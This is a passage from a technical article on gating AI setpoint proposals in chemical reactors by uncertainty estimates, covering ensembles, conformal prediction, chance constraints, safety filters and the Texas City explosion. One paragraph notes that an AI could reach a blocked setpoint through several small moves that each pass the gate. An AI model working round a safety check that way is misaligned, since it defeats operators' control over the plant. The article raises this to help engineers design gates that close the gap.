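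Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every decision. It also depends on a model setting called temperature (unrelated to the tank's temperature), which controls how random the output is. Vyas and Mercangöz ran their local models at zero, where ten answers to the same prompt would be almost identical, so agreement would be close to 100% regardless of their quality. Even with more randomness, a model that misreads an alarm the same way every time will give consistent but wrong answers.

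### Which method misses what

Most of these methods can run together, since a controller that makes one decision every five minutes has time to run several. Combining them helps only when they fail in different situations.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Distance from recorded situations, plus noise | Records of states, actions and results; a small set is enough to start | States without a sensor; changes in the plant since the records; a badly chosen similarity function |
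| Ensemble | Disagreement between models | Training records and several training runs | Errors that all the models share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread when parts of one network are off | Training records and one training run | Shared errors, as with an ensemble; often, how far the situation is from the training data |
| Conformal prediction | Size of past errors | Separate, recent errors: at least 19 for 95%, 999 for 99.9% | Conditions unlike the calibration period; poor coverage in rare situations |
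| T² and Q | How unusual the present measurements are | Records of normal running | The effect of the proposed action; faults that leave the measurements normal |
| Stated confidence of a language model | A probability that the model writes down | Past answers with known outcomes, to check it | Mistakes that the model makes confidently |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Variation in the model's output | Several calls per decision, with some randomness | Mistakes that the model repeats |

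## When is a confident controller wrong?

A confidence gate is most likely to do harm when an estimate has a narrow uncertainty range but is wrong, because the gate then permits the change. In the example reactor, the forecast might be 85 °C, give or take 1 °C, for a setpoint change that will take the tank to 92 °C. The error can come from the model, its training records, changes to the plant or a faulty thermometer. Most of these causes affect several estimators at once, so checking the estimate against a similar model often adds little.

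### Models that share an error

The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Measuring their disagreement doesn't involve comparing the input with the training data, a point *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes about networks that stand in for engineering simulations.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) is about AI judges that score other models' answers, but its algebra applies to forecasts too. The error of model $j$ is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the models and $u_j$ belongs to one of them. The spread between models reveals only the $u_j$ part. If the two parts have standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_u$, the average forecast of $J$ models has an error of

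$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2 / J}$$

Suppose five networks forecast the reactor's peak temperature with an error of 3 °C that they all share and individual errors of 1 °C. The spread of their forecasts suggests an uncertainty of about 1 °C, but the true uncertainty of their average is 3.03 °C. Using a hundred networks would reduce that only to 3.00 °C.

Language models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so better models will not necessarily make voting safer.

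Neve proposes leaving critical decisions to a "group of experts", several AI agents that each train on a different part of the data. The system then weights their outputs. Splitting the data helps with errors that come from one part of it, but not with errors that run through all of it, such as those from a thermometer that always read low.

Ensembles can still be useful. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain-tumour images, found that disagreement between three networks rose when the researchers corrupted the images, while a single network's confidence did not change. But the disagreement was small in absolute terms, so a gate with a fixed limit could have missed the rise. A gate that compared the disagreement with its usual level would have been more likely to detect it.

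An error shared by all the models in an ensemble can be detected only by comparing their predictions with something outside the ensemble. In a reactor, this could be a second thermometer of a different type or a heat balance that an engineer has calculated from the chemistry.

### Picking the best-looking option

Even a well-calibrated forecaster becomes overconfident when an optimiser chooses among its forecasts. Suppose 20 combinations of setpoint and feed rate would raise production in the example reactor, and all of them would actually bring the tank to a peak of 88 °C. The forecasts have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the optimiser picks the option with the lowest forecast peak, that forecast will average 84.3 °C, which is 3.7 °C (about 1.9 standard deviations) too low.

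The effect grows with the number of options. The last column gives how often a calibrated 95% interval for the chosen option contains the true value.

| Equally good options | Average error of the chosen forecast | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 95% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |

Real cases are usually milder. Forecasts for 82.0 and 82.1 °C have almost the same error, so a hundred closely spaced setpoints count as only a few independent options. And if one option is far better than the rest, the optimiser will mostly choose it for that reason rather than because of forecast error.

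Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the training itself involves picking maxima. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained controllers for a simulated polymerisation reactor from historical data alone. Many such methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The training target is

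$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The maximum runs over every possible next action $a'$, including those that nobody has tried in that state. If $Q$ is far too high for one of them, the maximum selects it and the error passes into the value of the action before. There is no record to correct it. As Durkin and colleagues explain, the result is gross overestimation and a policy that pursues rewards that do not exist.

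Common remedies, such as training two value functions, reduce the overestimation only slightly. Implicit Q-learning avoids the cause by evaluating only recorded actions, but this keeps the controller close to what the plant has done before. The controllers that Durkin and colleagues trained with implicit Q-learning, or by imitating the recorded actions, also had trouble settling exactly at the setpoint.

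Engineers should calibrate a gate's prediction intervals using moves that the optimiser chose, because a random sample of possible moves would make the forecasts look better than they are. The data will be incomplete, because the outcome of a refused move is never observed.

### Right on average, wrong during start-up

Suppose that start-ups fill 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. An interval with 95% coverage can miss the true value in 438 hours a year, and those could include all 88 start-up hours. An engineer who checked only the yearly coverage would not see that the interval fails during start-ups.

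Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, used five years of production records for about 1,200 batches of a chemical mixture for chipmaking. Their model predicted the quality of each batch from its raw materials, and they used conformal prediction to add 90% intervals. The intervals covered more than 90% of batches in the middle of the measured quality range but less than 90% near the control limits, especially the upper one. The model was trained on few such batches, and its errors on them were larger.

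The intervals were therefore least reliable for the batches that mattered most. They warned of only about 80% of the batches that ended up outside the limits, though the model's forecasts without intervals caught only 1.9%.

The usual remedy is to calibrate separately for each operating regime, which *ConfGuard* (2026) does for equipment that runs under several conditions. The example reactor would have separate lists of past errors for steady running, setpoint changes and start-ups. This works because the operators know when they are starting up. Separate calibration would not directly fix the problem that Gao and colleagues found, because nobody knows a batch's true quality at the time of the forecast. Engineers could group batches by predicted quality instead, but a batch with a badly wrong prediction would land in the wrong group.

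Separate lists also fill slowly. A plant with four start-ups a year would need nearly five years to collect the 19 separate errors needed for a 95% interval. Until then, there is a good case for not letting the AI propose setpoints during start-up.

### Records from a plant held steady

Two years of records from a well-run plant may contain very little about what happens when someone changes something. Suppose the loop in the example reactor holds 80 °C with the cooling valve 40% open on most days and 60% open when the feed is more reactive. Because the temperature is the same either way, a simple model fitted to these records will estimate that the valve has no effect on it. With 105,120 entries a year, the model will give this estimate very high confidence, and so will every member of an ensemble. In fact, leaving the valve at 40% on a day with reactive feed would let the tank overheat.

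Setpoint records have the same weakness. If operators raise the target to 84 °C only when the feed is weakly reactive, the records show many hours at 84 °C without incident. A learned controller may then propose 84 °C for a more reactive feed. If no instrument measures reactivity, novelty detection won't find anything unusual either.

Feedback can also hide small faults from a monitor. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark simulation of a chemical plant. The faults were temperature disturbances in the reactor's cooling water or a feed stream, at a small fraction of their usual strength. Monitoring with principal component analysis, the method behind $T^2$ and $Q$, missed all of them. The paper's explanation is that the control loops bend the normal data into a curved shape, which a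 linear method fits badly. Methods that allow for curvature did detect faults.

The best remedy for poor records is to make small test moves at random times, so that they do not coincide with changes in the feed or weather. If the peak temperature varies by 1 °C from run to run, 50 test moves and 50 comparison periods without one would give the move's average effect with a standard error of 0.2 °C. Such tests reduce product quality somewhat, and they are only possible under conditions where the plant is already known to be safe, which at first excludes 88 °C.

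### A plant that has changed

Calibration describes the plant as it was when engineers collected the data. Catalysts then age, deposits build up on cooling surfaces and suppliers change. This difference between training and present conditions is called distribution shift. Gao and colleagues separate two kinds. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when raw materials from a new supplier have different properties. In concept drift, the same inputs lead to different results. Novelty detection may catch data drift, but no one can detect pure concept drift without measuring the outcome.

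Fouling in the example reactor can make a runaway harder to stop while the displayed tank temperature stays steady. Suppose deposits reduce the jacket's cooling by a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.08 units per degree. To hold the tank at 80 °C, the loop runs the jacket at 67.5 °C instead of 70 °C, a change an operator could easily overlook. But the temperature at which full cooling can no longer stop a runaway has fallen from about 104 °C to 100 °C, which is exactly where the trip acts. A forecaster calibrated on the clean jacket would give the same narrow intervals as before.

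There is a theorem on how much drift conformal prediction can tolerate. For a version that works with models trained on one record after another, *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that

$$P(\text{interval contains the true value}) \ge 1 - 2\alpha - 2\bar{d}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted share of misses and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between past conditions and the present one. The distance, known as total variation, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the guarantee is 90% without drift, 70% at a distance of 0.1 and nothing at all at 0.45. Actual coverage may be much higher than the guarantee. The difficulty in a plant is that nobody knows $\bar{d}$, and the theorem also assumes independent records, which readings taken every five minutes are not.

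During the five years Gao and colleagues studied, a raw-material supplier moved production to another site, and there was also slower drift throughout. Without retraining, the model's 90% intervals contained fewer than 90% of the true values. Coverage improved as they retrained the model more often, but it came close to 90% only when they retrained every five batches, or about every ten days at that plant. Retraining every 100 batches, roughly twice a year, improved the forecasts only slightly.

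Frequent retraining improves the forecasts, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In one comparison, out-of-range predictions fell by about 80%. In another, the number of forecasts off by more than half the width of the control limits fell by 25–30% after the sudden change and 10–15% under gradual drift.

Methods designed to handle drift can also fail because of it. In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, Choi (2026) adapted prediction intervals for low-cost air-quality sensors to new conditions, using new sensor readings but no new reference measurements. Coverage was still well below the target when conditions changed from spring to autumn or from one year to the next. Air sensors differ greatly from reactors, but plants that wait for laboratory results also lack prompt reference measurements.

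*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, recommends detecting drift with reference measurements instead of relying on the optimiser's confidence. Staff decide in advance what will trigger a response, such as recent forecast errors exceeding a limit. When that happens, they pause the optimisation, set aside all data since the last good check, recalibrate, and measure the references again before resuming. For the example reactor, the references could include a regular check of the thermometer and a test of how much heat the jacket removes. Frequent retraining without such checks is risky because a model retrained on readings from a faulty thermometer will learn the fault.

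### False measurements and Texas City

Every estimate in the gate starts from the measurements. Suppose a coating on the thermometer makes it read 5 °C low. The control loop holds the reading at 80 °C while the tank is at 85 °C, and the AI bases its next proposal on 80 °C. Even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated for a tank at 80 °C, it may be wrong for this one.

A heat balance would reveal the error. At 85 °C the reaction produces 1.41 units of heat, and the cooling water carries all of it away. With the jacket at 70.9 °C, a tank at 80 °C would lose only 0.91 units. An engineer who measures the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water would find over 50% more heat than expected from the thermometer's reading of 80 °C.

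Statistical correction is less dependable when true values are missing. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) combined readings from several biased sensors and compared ways to calibrate the resulting intervals. Intervals calibrated against true values contained the true value about as often as intended. Without true values, the model's own variance gave the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value too often in some conditions. Intervals anchored to corrected sensor readings also missed too often on some datasets.

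The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, began with a false measurement. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The level instrument covered only a 1.5-metre range near the bottom. For three hours the operators pumped liquid in with the outlet valve shut, while the display showed the level slowly falling.

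| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The likely cause was that technicians had calibrated the instrument for a liquid of a different density. The operator at the control board expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the display looked right to him. A second high-level alarm should have sounded at 2.4 metres, but it was broken, and he took its silence as confirmation of the reading. The glass for checking the level by eye had for years been too dirty to read.

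A mass balance would have contradicted all of this. At 10:10, the meters showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was also false, since probably nothing was leaving. Even so, the readings imply a surplus of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 105 cubic metres an hour. The tower holds roughly 11 cubic metres per metre of height, so the level should have been rising by about 9 metres an hour. At that rate, it would have passed through the instrument's entire range within ten minutes. The relief valves opened at 13:14, almost three hours later.

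Neve claims that an AI model monitoring such balances could have detected the discrepancy, "preventing the disaster at minimal cost". The numbers support the claim about detection, but the calculation takes only a subtraction and a division. HSE had already recommended mass balance summaries on control displays after a similar explosion at Milford Haven in 1994. At Texas City, the inflow and outflow were on separate screens, the control system did not calculate a balance, and the start-up procedure did not include a step for operators to calculate one.

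A learned model might have done worse than the subtraction. The unit had gone through 18 earlier start-ups in five years, one short of the 19 needed for a 95% interval. Counting the last start-up, the liquid rose above the instrument's range in 15 of 19, so the records do not contain its true level in those cases. A novelty detector trained on these records could have learned that a reading near the top of the range was normal for a start-up.

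It is harder to say whether a warning would have prevented the explosion. At 12:42 the operator became concerned about the missing outflow and began to open the valve, but by then it was too late. The hot liquid leaving the tower heated the incoming feed, which helped push the contents over the top. A warning at 10:20 might have prompted him to act more than two hours earlier.

But people at the refinery could easily have ignored a balance warning too, because they were used to carrying on despite warnings. The one working high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 that morning, and the level had exceeded its limit 65 times in the 19 start-ups. Supervisors knew the level instrument needed repair but had put off the repair until after the restart. One of them had stopped the alarm checks the day before because there was no time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed organisational and safety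 deficiencies at all levels of BP.

The tower had no automatic shut-off for high level, which would have depended less on the operators' judgement. The faulty instrument's reading stayed above the first alarm's limit all morning, so a shut-off at that limit would have stopped the feed unless someone had bypassed it.

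## How does an uncertainty estimate become permission to change a setpoint?

Suppose the estimate is sound. The thermometer in the example reactor is clean, and the records cover the present conditions. Five networks forecast that a proposed setpoint change will bring the tank to a peak of 86 °C, with a standard deviation of 2.35 °C. The high alarm sounds at 90 °C. That peak is 4 °C below the alarm, or 1.7 standard deviations, and engineers have to decide in advance whether that margin is enough to allow the change.

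### A margin that grows with the uncertainty

They usually write the decision as a chance constraint, which requires the plant to stay within a limit with at least a stated probability. For a peak temperature $T$, a limit $b$ and an accepted chance $\varepsilon$ of exceeding it, the constraint is

$$P(T \le b) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The gate can't test this directly, because the peak has not happened yet. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, though, the probability depends only on how many standard deviations $\sigma$ lie between the forecast $\mu$ and the limit. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations that gives exactly the required probability. The condition is then $(b - \mu)/\sigma \ge z$, which rearranges to

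$$\mu + z\sigma \le b$$

For 99%, $z$ is 2.33. The proposed step gives 86 + 2.33 × 2.35, or 91.5 °C, so the gate rejects it. A smaller step with a forecast of 83.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C gives 87.0 °C, so the gate permits it. According to the bell curve, the larger step has a 4.4% chance of setting off the alarm, and the smaller one about 7 in a million. The second figure deserves little trust, because no plant has enough records to check the curve's shape that far from the middle.

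Mowbray and colleagues start from a margin that does not depend on the bell curve. The Cantelli inequality holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance:

$$P(T - \mu \ge \delta) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \delta^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the margin

$$\delta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

At 99% this margin is 9.95 standard deviations instead of 2.33. Adding it would put even the smaller step at 98.4 °C, and the gate would refuse that step unless the standard deviation fell below 0.65 °C. Mowbray and colleagues accept that this margin is too cautious to be useful, so they multiply it by a factor between 0 and 1, which they tune in simulation. Shrinking the margin removes the inequality's guarantee, so the evidence for safety is the simulated runs.

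Conformal prediction is a compromise in which the gate adds a high quantile of the model's past errors to the forecast. For 99% coverage, this requires at least 99 separate errors.

Even a 99% limit could allow many alarms, because it applies to each decision separately and the AI makes 105,120 decisions a year. If every permitted proposal were exactly at the limit, the alarm would sound about 1,050 times a year. Most proposals should stay well short of it, but if running hot is more profitable, the controller will tend to propose setpoints close to whatever limit it has. In the simulated polymer reactor of Tan and colleagues, the most productive temperature profile stayed at the upper limit for most of the batch.

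### Several limits at several moments

A real gate checks more than one number. Suppose it checks temperature, pressure and liquid level at six times over the next half hour, which makes 18 checks. A joint chance constraint requires at least the stated probability that all 18 pass.

The simplest way to limit the combined chance of failure uses Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one check failing is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. With eighteen checks at 1% each, that chance could be as high as 18%. To keep it at or below 1%, engineers can allow each check a 0.056% chance of failing, which raises $z$ from 2.33 to 3.26. The smaller step then comes out at 88.4 °C and still passes.

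Boole's inequality covers the worst case, in which no two failures ever coincide, but failures in a reactor mostly do coincide. A tank that is too hot after 15 minutes is probably still too hot after 20, and its pressure rises with the temperature. If all 18 failures always occurred together, the total probability of failure would be 1% without any adjustment. The margin is therefore wider than necessary, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the inequality alone.

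Some controllers skip the joint calculation. Tan and colleagues require a 95% probability of meeting the constraint at each time step separately. Their two-hour batch has 144 steps, and the 5% chances of violation allowed at each step add up to 720%, so the requirement guarantees no useful probability for the whole batch.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, avoid splitting the constraint. They simulate the controlled process many times and keep only the worst moment of each run:

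$$C = \max_{j,t}\; g_{j,t}$$

Here $g_{j,t}$ measures how far the process is beyond limit $j$ at time $t$, and it is negative when the process is within the limit. A run passes if $C \le 0$, and the share of passing runs estimates the joint probability. The simulated runs already include correlations between failures, so these need no special treatment.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues allow for sampling error in the count by using a lower confidence bound. If a thousand runs produce no violations, we can be 99% confident that at least 99.5% of all such runs would pass. Raising that 99.5% to 99.9% at the same confidence would take about 4,600 runs without a violation. These bounds apply to the simulator, and to the plant only as far as the simulator resembles it.

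### Weighing a gain against a trip

The choice of 99% can come from costs, provided that the damage is something money can repair. Suppose that a good step in the example reactor earns $200 and that a trip costs $20,000 in lost production and restart work. If the chance of a trip is $p$, permitting the step earns on average

$$(1-p) \times 200 - p \times 20{,}000$$

dollars, and refusing it earns nothing. With a gain $G$ and a loss $L$, permission pays only if

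$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

which here is 200/20,200, or about 1%. Only the ratio matters. A step that earns $20 needs a trip probability below 0.1%.

The rule is sensitive to errors in $p$. If the estimator gives 1% but the true probability is 3%, each step loses about $400 on average. Showing with 95% confidence that a probability is below 1% takes 299 separate cases without a trip.

The decision also depends on which event $p$ refers to. The trip acts at 100 °C, and for a forecast of 86 ± 2.35 °C the bell curve puts the chance of reaching 100 °C at about one in a billion. With that figure, the cost rule would permit the step that the 90 °C limit refused. But the networks learned from records in which the cooling valve worked. If the valve sticks in its normal position, a tank above 90 °C keeps heating until the trip acts, so the real chance of a trip depends largely on the valve, which the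 bell curve doesn't account for. Applying the 1% threshold at the alarm treats every alarm as a trip. On paper that is too strict, and it loses production, but it avoids relying on a one-in-a-billion estimate that nobody can check.

The same arithmetic must not set the limit for loss of life. If a company values a death at $10 million, the rule permits a step worth $200 whenever the chance of a death is below 1 in 50,000. If all 105,120 proposals in a year were worth $200 and carried a risk just under that limit, about two people would die each year at one reactor, and the financial gain would roughly equal the value assigned to their deaths.

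The rule judges each decision separately, but the danger to a worker adds up over the year. Also, with any finite price on a life, a large enough gain justifies the risk, even though the worker who bears it doesn't receive the gain. The limit for fatal accidents therefore has to be set outside the gate, as a tolerable frequency per year for the plant. Within that limit, comparing costs is a reasonable way to choose between actions.

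### Thresholds, margins and smaller steps

The gate in the first section used a simpler test than a chance constraint. It rejected any proposal with an uncertainty above 2 °C, regardless of the forecast temperature. The table compares that fixed threshold with the 99% margin below 90 °C.

| Forecast peak | Fixed threshold of 2 °C | Forecast plus 2.33 standard deviations | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
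| 83.5 ± 1.5 °C | Permit | 87.0 °C | Permit |
| 86 ± 2.35 °C | Refuse | 91.5 °C | Refuse |
| 88 ± 1.9 °C | Permit | 92.4 °C | Refuse |
| 82 ± 2.35 °C | Refuse | 87.5 °C | Permit |
| 70 ± 8 °C | Refuse | 88.6 °C | Permit |

The fixed threshold wrongly permits the move in the third row, where the forecast is fairly precise but too close to the alarm, and blocks a harmless move in the fourth. The chance constraint handles both rows better, but it permits the last proposal, for which the model can hardly forecast the temperature. A standard deviation of 8 °C suggests conditions far from those in the records, where the bell curve is least reliable. A peak of 70 °C may also be unsafe, because a cool tank accumulates unreacted material. A sensible gate applies both tests and has both a lower and an upper temperature limit.

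A gate can search for a smaller step that passes instead of rejecting the proposed one. Suppose the forecast and its standard deviation both change linearly between the smaller step (83.5 ± 1.5 °C) and the larger one (86 ± 2.35 °C). The largest step that meets the constraint then has a forecast of 85.2 °C and a standard deviation of 2.07 °C, which is about two thirds of the way from the smaller step to the larger one.

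If the gate checks each reduced step separately, an AI can still reach a blocked setpoint of 88 °C through several small moves that each pass. This is acceptable if the plant settles after every move and engineers refit the model with the new measurements, because those measurements then justify the lower uncertainty at the next step. Without the waiting and refitting, the gate only delays the move it blocked. A limit on the total change per day would help.

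Shrinking a proposal is also risky when it has several parts. If the AI proposes raising the feed rate and lowering the jacket temperature together, shrinking only the temperature change leaves more heat and too little cooling. The gate should scale both changes by the same factor and repeat the forecast, because even a proportional cut can behave differently from the original.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

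Another design relies less on judging the AI's proposals than on checking whether the plant can still recover from them. In the Simplex architecture, which comes from research on control software, a complex controller runs the plant while a simple, well-tested one stands by. A switch gives control to the simple controller before the plant leaves the region from which it can recover. Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the switch and the boundary of the region, but not the complex controller.

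In the example, the simple controller could be a fixed rule that opens the cooling valve fully and returns the setpoint to 80 °C. Suppose that in the worst case the tank warms by 1 °C a minute, the switch checks the temperature every five minutes, and the jacket takes another five minutes to cool. The tank could warm by 10 °C between crossing the boundary and receiving full cooling. To keep the tank below the trip at 100 °C, the boundary for handing over to the simple controller must be 90 °C. If the switch checked every ten seconds, the boundary could be almost 95 °C.

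The boundary needs to be updated as the plant ages, because the region shrinks. The fouled jacket in the previous section lowered the region's upper edge from about 104 °C to 100 °C. It also takes longer to bring the temperature down.

Simplex does not need an estimate of the AI's confidence, so overconfidence cannot affect its decision to switch to the simple controller. But it switches only after a bad setpoint has gone through, leaving the simple controller to deal with the result. A confidence gate can trigger the switch earlier.

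A predictive safety filter checks for a way back before it lets an action through. It solves an optimisation problem like the one in MPC, but with a different aim:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2$$

The predicted states must stay within the limits at every step, and the last one must lie in a region where the simple controller is known to be safe. The filter chooses the first move $u_0$ to be as close as possible to the AI's proposal $u_{\text{AI}}$ while keeping a safe path to that region. If the proposal itself allows such a path, the filter leaves it unchanged. To account for uncertainty, the filter tightens the limits by a margin of $z\sigma$, which grows for later steps.

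The filter can permit changes that a chance constraint on the setpoint itself would reject. Suppose that a setpoint of 88 °C, left in place for half an hour, would probably set off the alarm. In the first five minutes, the tank might reach only 83 °C, and full cooling could still bring it back without an alarm. The filter lets the change begin and tests again five minutes later. If full cooling could no longer prevent an alarm after another five minutes, the filter substitutes a lower setpoint. If it finds no solution, it can follow the last return path it calculated.

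The filter's reliability depends on how accurately it models the recovery. Mowbray and colleagues make this objection to methods that use optimal control to correct a learned controller's actions, and Durkin and colleagues note that related techniques with strong guarantees often assume an accurate model of the process. Both designs also depend on the cooling valve working. If the valve is stuck, the simple controller can't recover the tank, which is one reason the safety system stops the feed by separate means.

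### Adding a consequence gate

A basic consequence gate checks the result that a digital twin predicts, with no margin for error. In the first section, the gate allowed a setpoint of 88 °C because the predicted peak of 89 °C was below the 90 °C limit. If the twin's past forecasts of such peaks had errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the predicted peak plus a 99% margin would be 91.3 °C, and the gate would block the change.

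Engineers can also run the twin many times with different values for whatever they are unsure of, such as the reaction rate, the state of the jacket or the starting temperature. If 299 randomly varied runs all stay within the limits, engineers can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation in the twin is below 1%. At half a second each, the runs take two and a half minutes, which is short enough to fit between two proposals. They can't reveal an error in the twin's structure, such as a side reaction missing from its equations, because all 299 runs would share it.

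The twin also needs a starting state, including the amount of unreacted material, which no sensor in the example measures. Clevenger, Akundi and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Informed Dynamic Risk Control of Safety-Critical Reaction Processes with Bayesian State Estimation*, propose estimating such quantities with a filter that keeps a probability for each possible state instead of a single best guess. Their controller then plans with a tube, a band around the intended path wide enough to contain the effect of bounded errors, and tightens the limits accordingly. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no violation rates.

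A consequence gate can test events that are missing from the records. For example, simulating the 88 °C setpoint with a stuck cooling valve and a small upset would reveal the risk of runaway described in the first section. Tan and colleagues build a similar test into their controller. One of its constraints is that the temperature the reactor would reach if cooling failed completely must stay below 109 °C throughout the batch. This prevents the controller from letting too much unreacted material build up, even when the actual temperature looks normal.

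The obvious way to combine the two gates is to require a proposal to pass both. Suppose each gate wrongly passes 10% of bad proposals and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. If their errors are unrelated, together they pass only 1% of bad proposals but block almost 10% of good ones. If both rely on the same faulty thermometer, up to 10% of bad proposals may still pass. The benefit therefore depends on how different the gates are, so a twin built from heat and mass balances is a better check on a learned forecaster than a twin trained on the forecaster's own records.

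### Tests on learned numerical controllers

The available studies mostly build the margin into the controller instead of placing a separate gate behind it. All four studies below used simulated processes.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning policy to grow a cyanobacterium that makes a blue pigment. The policy set the light and the nitrate feed, subject to one limit on nitrate and another on the ratio of pigment to biomass. They first trained it without safety margins on these limits. They then simulated runs of this first policy and used the process's spread around its average to set an initial margin for each limit at each moment. An optimiser scaled the margins up or down, retraining the policy each time, until the lower confidence bound on the share of runs that stayed within the limits was close to the target. This took no more than 13 rounds.

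They did this once with known equations, in which three parameters varied by about 10%, and once with a Gaussian process model fitted to eight simulated batches. Without margins, the policy stayed within both limits in 51% of 1,000 runs with the known equations and 24% with the Gaussian process. These rates are roughly what one should expect from a controller that keeps only the average within the limit, because around half the runs would exceed a single limit, and more limits and time steps add chances to fail.

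Mowbray and colleagues (2021) simulated microalgae that produce lutein, another pigment. Their policy makes one decision a day for six days, under three limits. They fitted a Gaussian process model to 32 simulated batches and used its variance to set both the margins and the penalty on unfamiliar conditions. They aimed for a 99.9% probability of staying within the limits and tested the policy on 500 runs of the original equations, with parameters varying by about 5%.

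| Study | Target | Limits kept without a margin | Limits kept with a margin | Cost of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, known equations | 99% | 51% of runs | 100% | 2% less product |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, model fitted to data | 95% | 24% | 97% | 11% less product |
| Mowbray and colleagues | 99.9% | 5–7% | 100% | 8% lower score for product and smooth control |

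The figures without a margin in the last row come from a different controller, an MPC optimiser that had the exact equations but ignored the variation in their parameters. It kept to the limits in 15% of runs and scored 24% below the learned policy. Close to the limits, it often found no solution. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to MPC, because the study did not include versions that allow for uncertainty.

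The 100% in that row also cannot confirm 99.9% reliability, because a controller that kept to the limits in only 99.4% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 500 runs without a violation. Even so, both studies provide good evidence that a margin is worthwhile, since giving up 2–11% of the product or score turned controllers that often broke their limits into ones that rarely did.

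However, neither policy checks anything while it runs. The margin affects training, and the finished policy returns an action for each set of measurements. If the jacket fouls or the feed changes, the margin doesn't change. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance will probably suffer if a batch starts from conditions unlike those in training. A separate gate would still help detect such cases.

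Durkin and colleagues (2025) do intervene while the controller runs. Their simulated reactor switches between polymer grades, and thermal runaway begins at about 365 K, 10 K above the hottest setpoint. The controllers learned from 100 recorded runs per scenario under conventional control. A second network then estimates the cost $c(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the software moves each proposed action a little way downhill:

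$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a c(s,a)$$

Here $\nabla_a c$ is the slope of the cost with respect to the action, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Durkin and colleagues restrict the network so that its predicted cost has a single minimum over actions for each state. An unrestricted network predicted the cost more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20 for the restricted one, but its corrections worked less well. For the coolant temperature, the two networks often implied changes in opposite directions. Accuracy on recorded actions was evidently a poor guide to how well a network predicted the effects of other actions.

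A controller trained to imitate the records averaged 39.5 without the correction and 71.3 with it, on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best. The better controller, trained with implicit Q-learning, rose only from 92.0 to 92.3. During start-up, the correction lowered this controller's average slightly, from 98.6 to 96.7, but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, which matters more for safety.

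Durkin and colleagues call this a safety layer, but it is not a confidence gate. Its cost function is the sum of the deviations from the temperature and concentration setpoints, with no uncertainty estimate or safety-limit term. The correction therefore pulls the plant towards those setpoints, whether or not the route there is safe. With the imitating controller, it produced faster changes and some overshoot. Durkin and colleagues report that the reactor stayed within safe bounds in those runs, and suggest adding limit violations to the cost function.

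Tan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of a chance constraint during operation, using a Gaussian-process controller. The controller refits its model after each batch, chooses three control inputs every 50 seconds, predicts ten minutes ahead, and has to keep the reactor temperature within 2 °C of 90 °C. When the target was 90 °C, the constraint made no visible difference, because the target lay midway between the limits and the controller already avoided uncertain actions due to a variance penalty in its objective.

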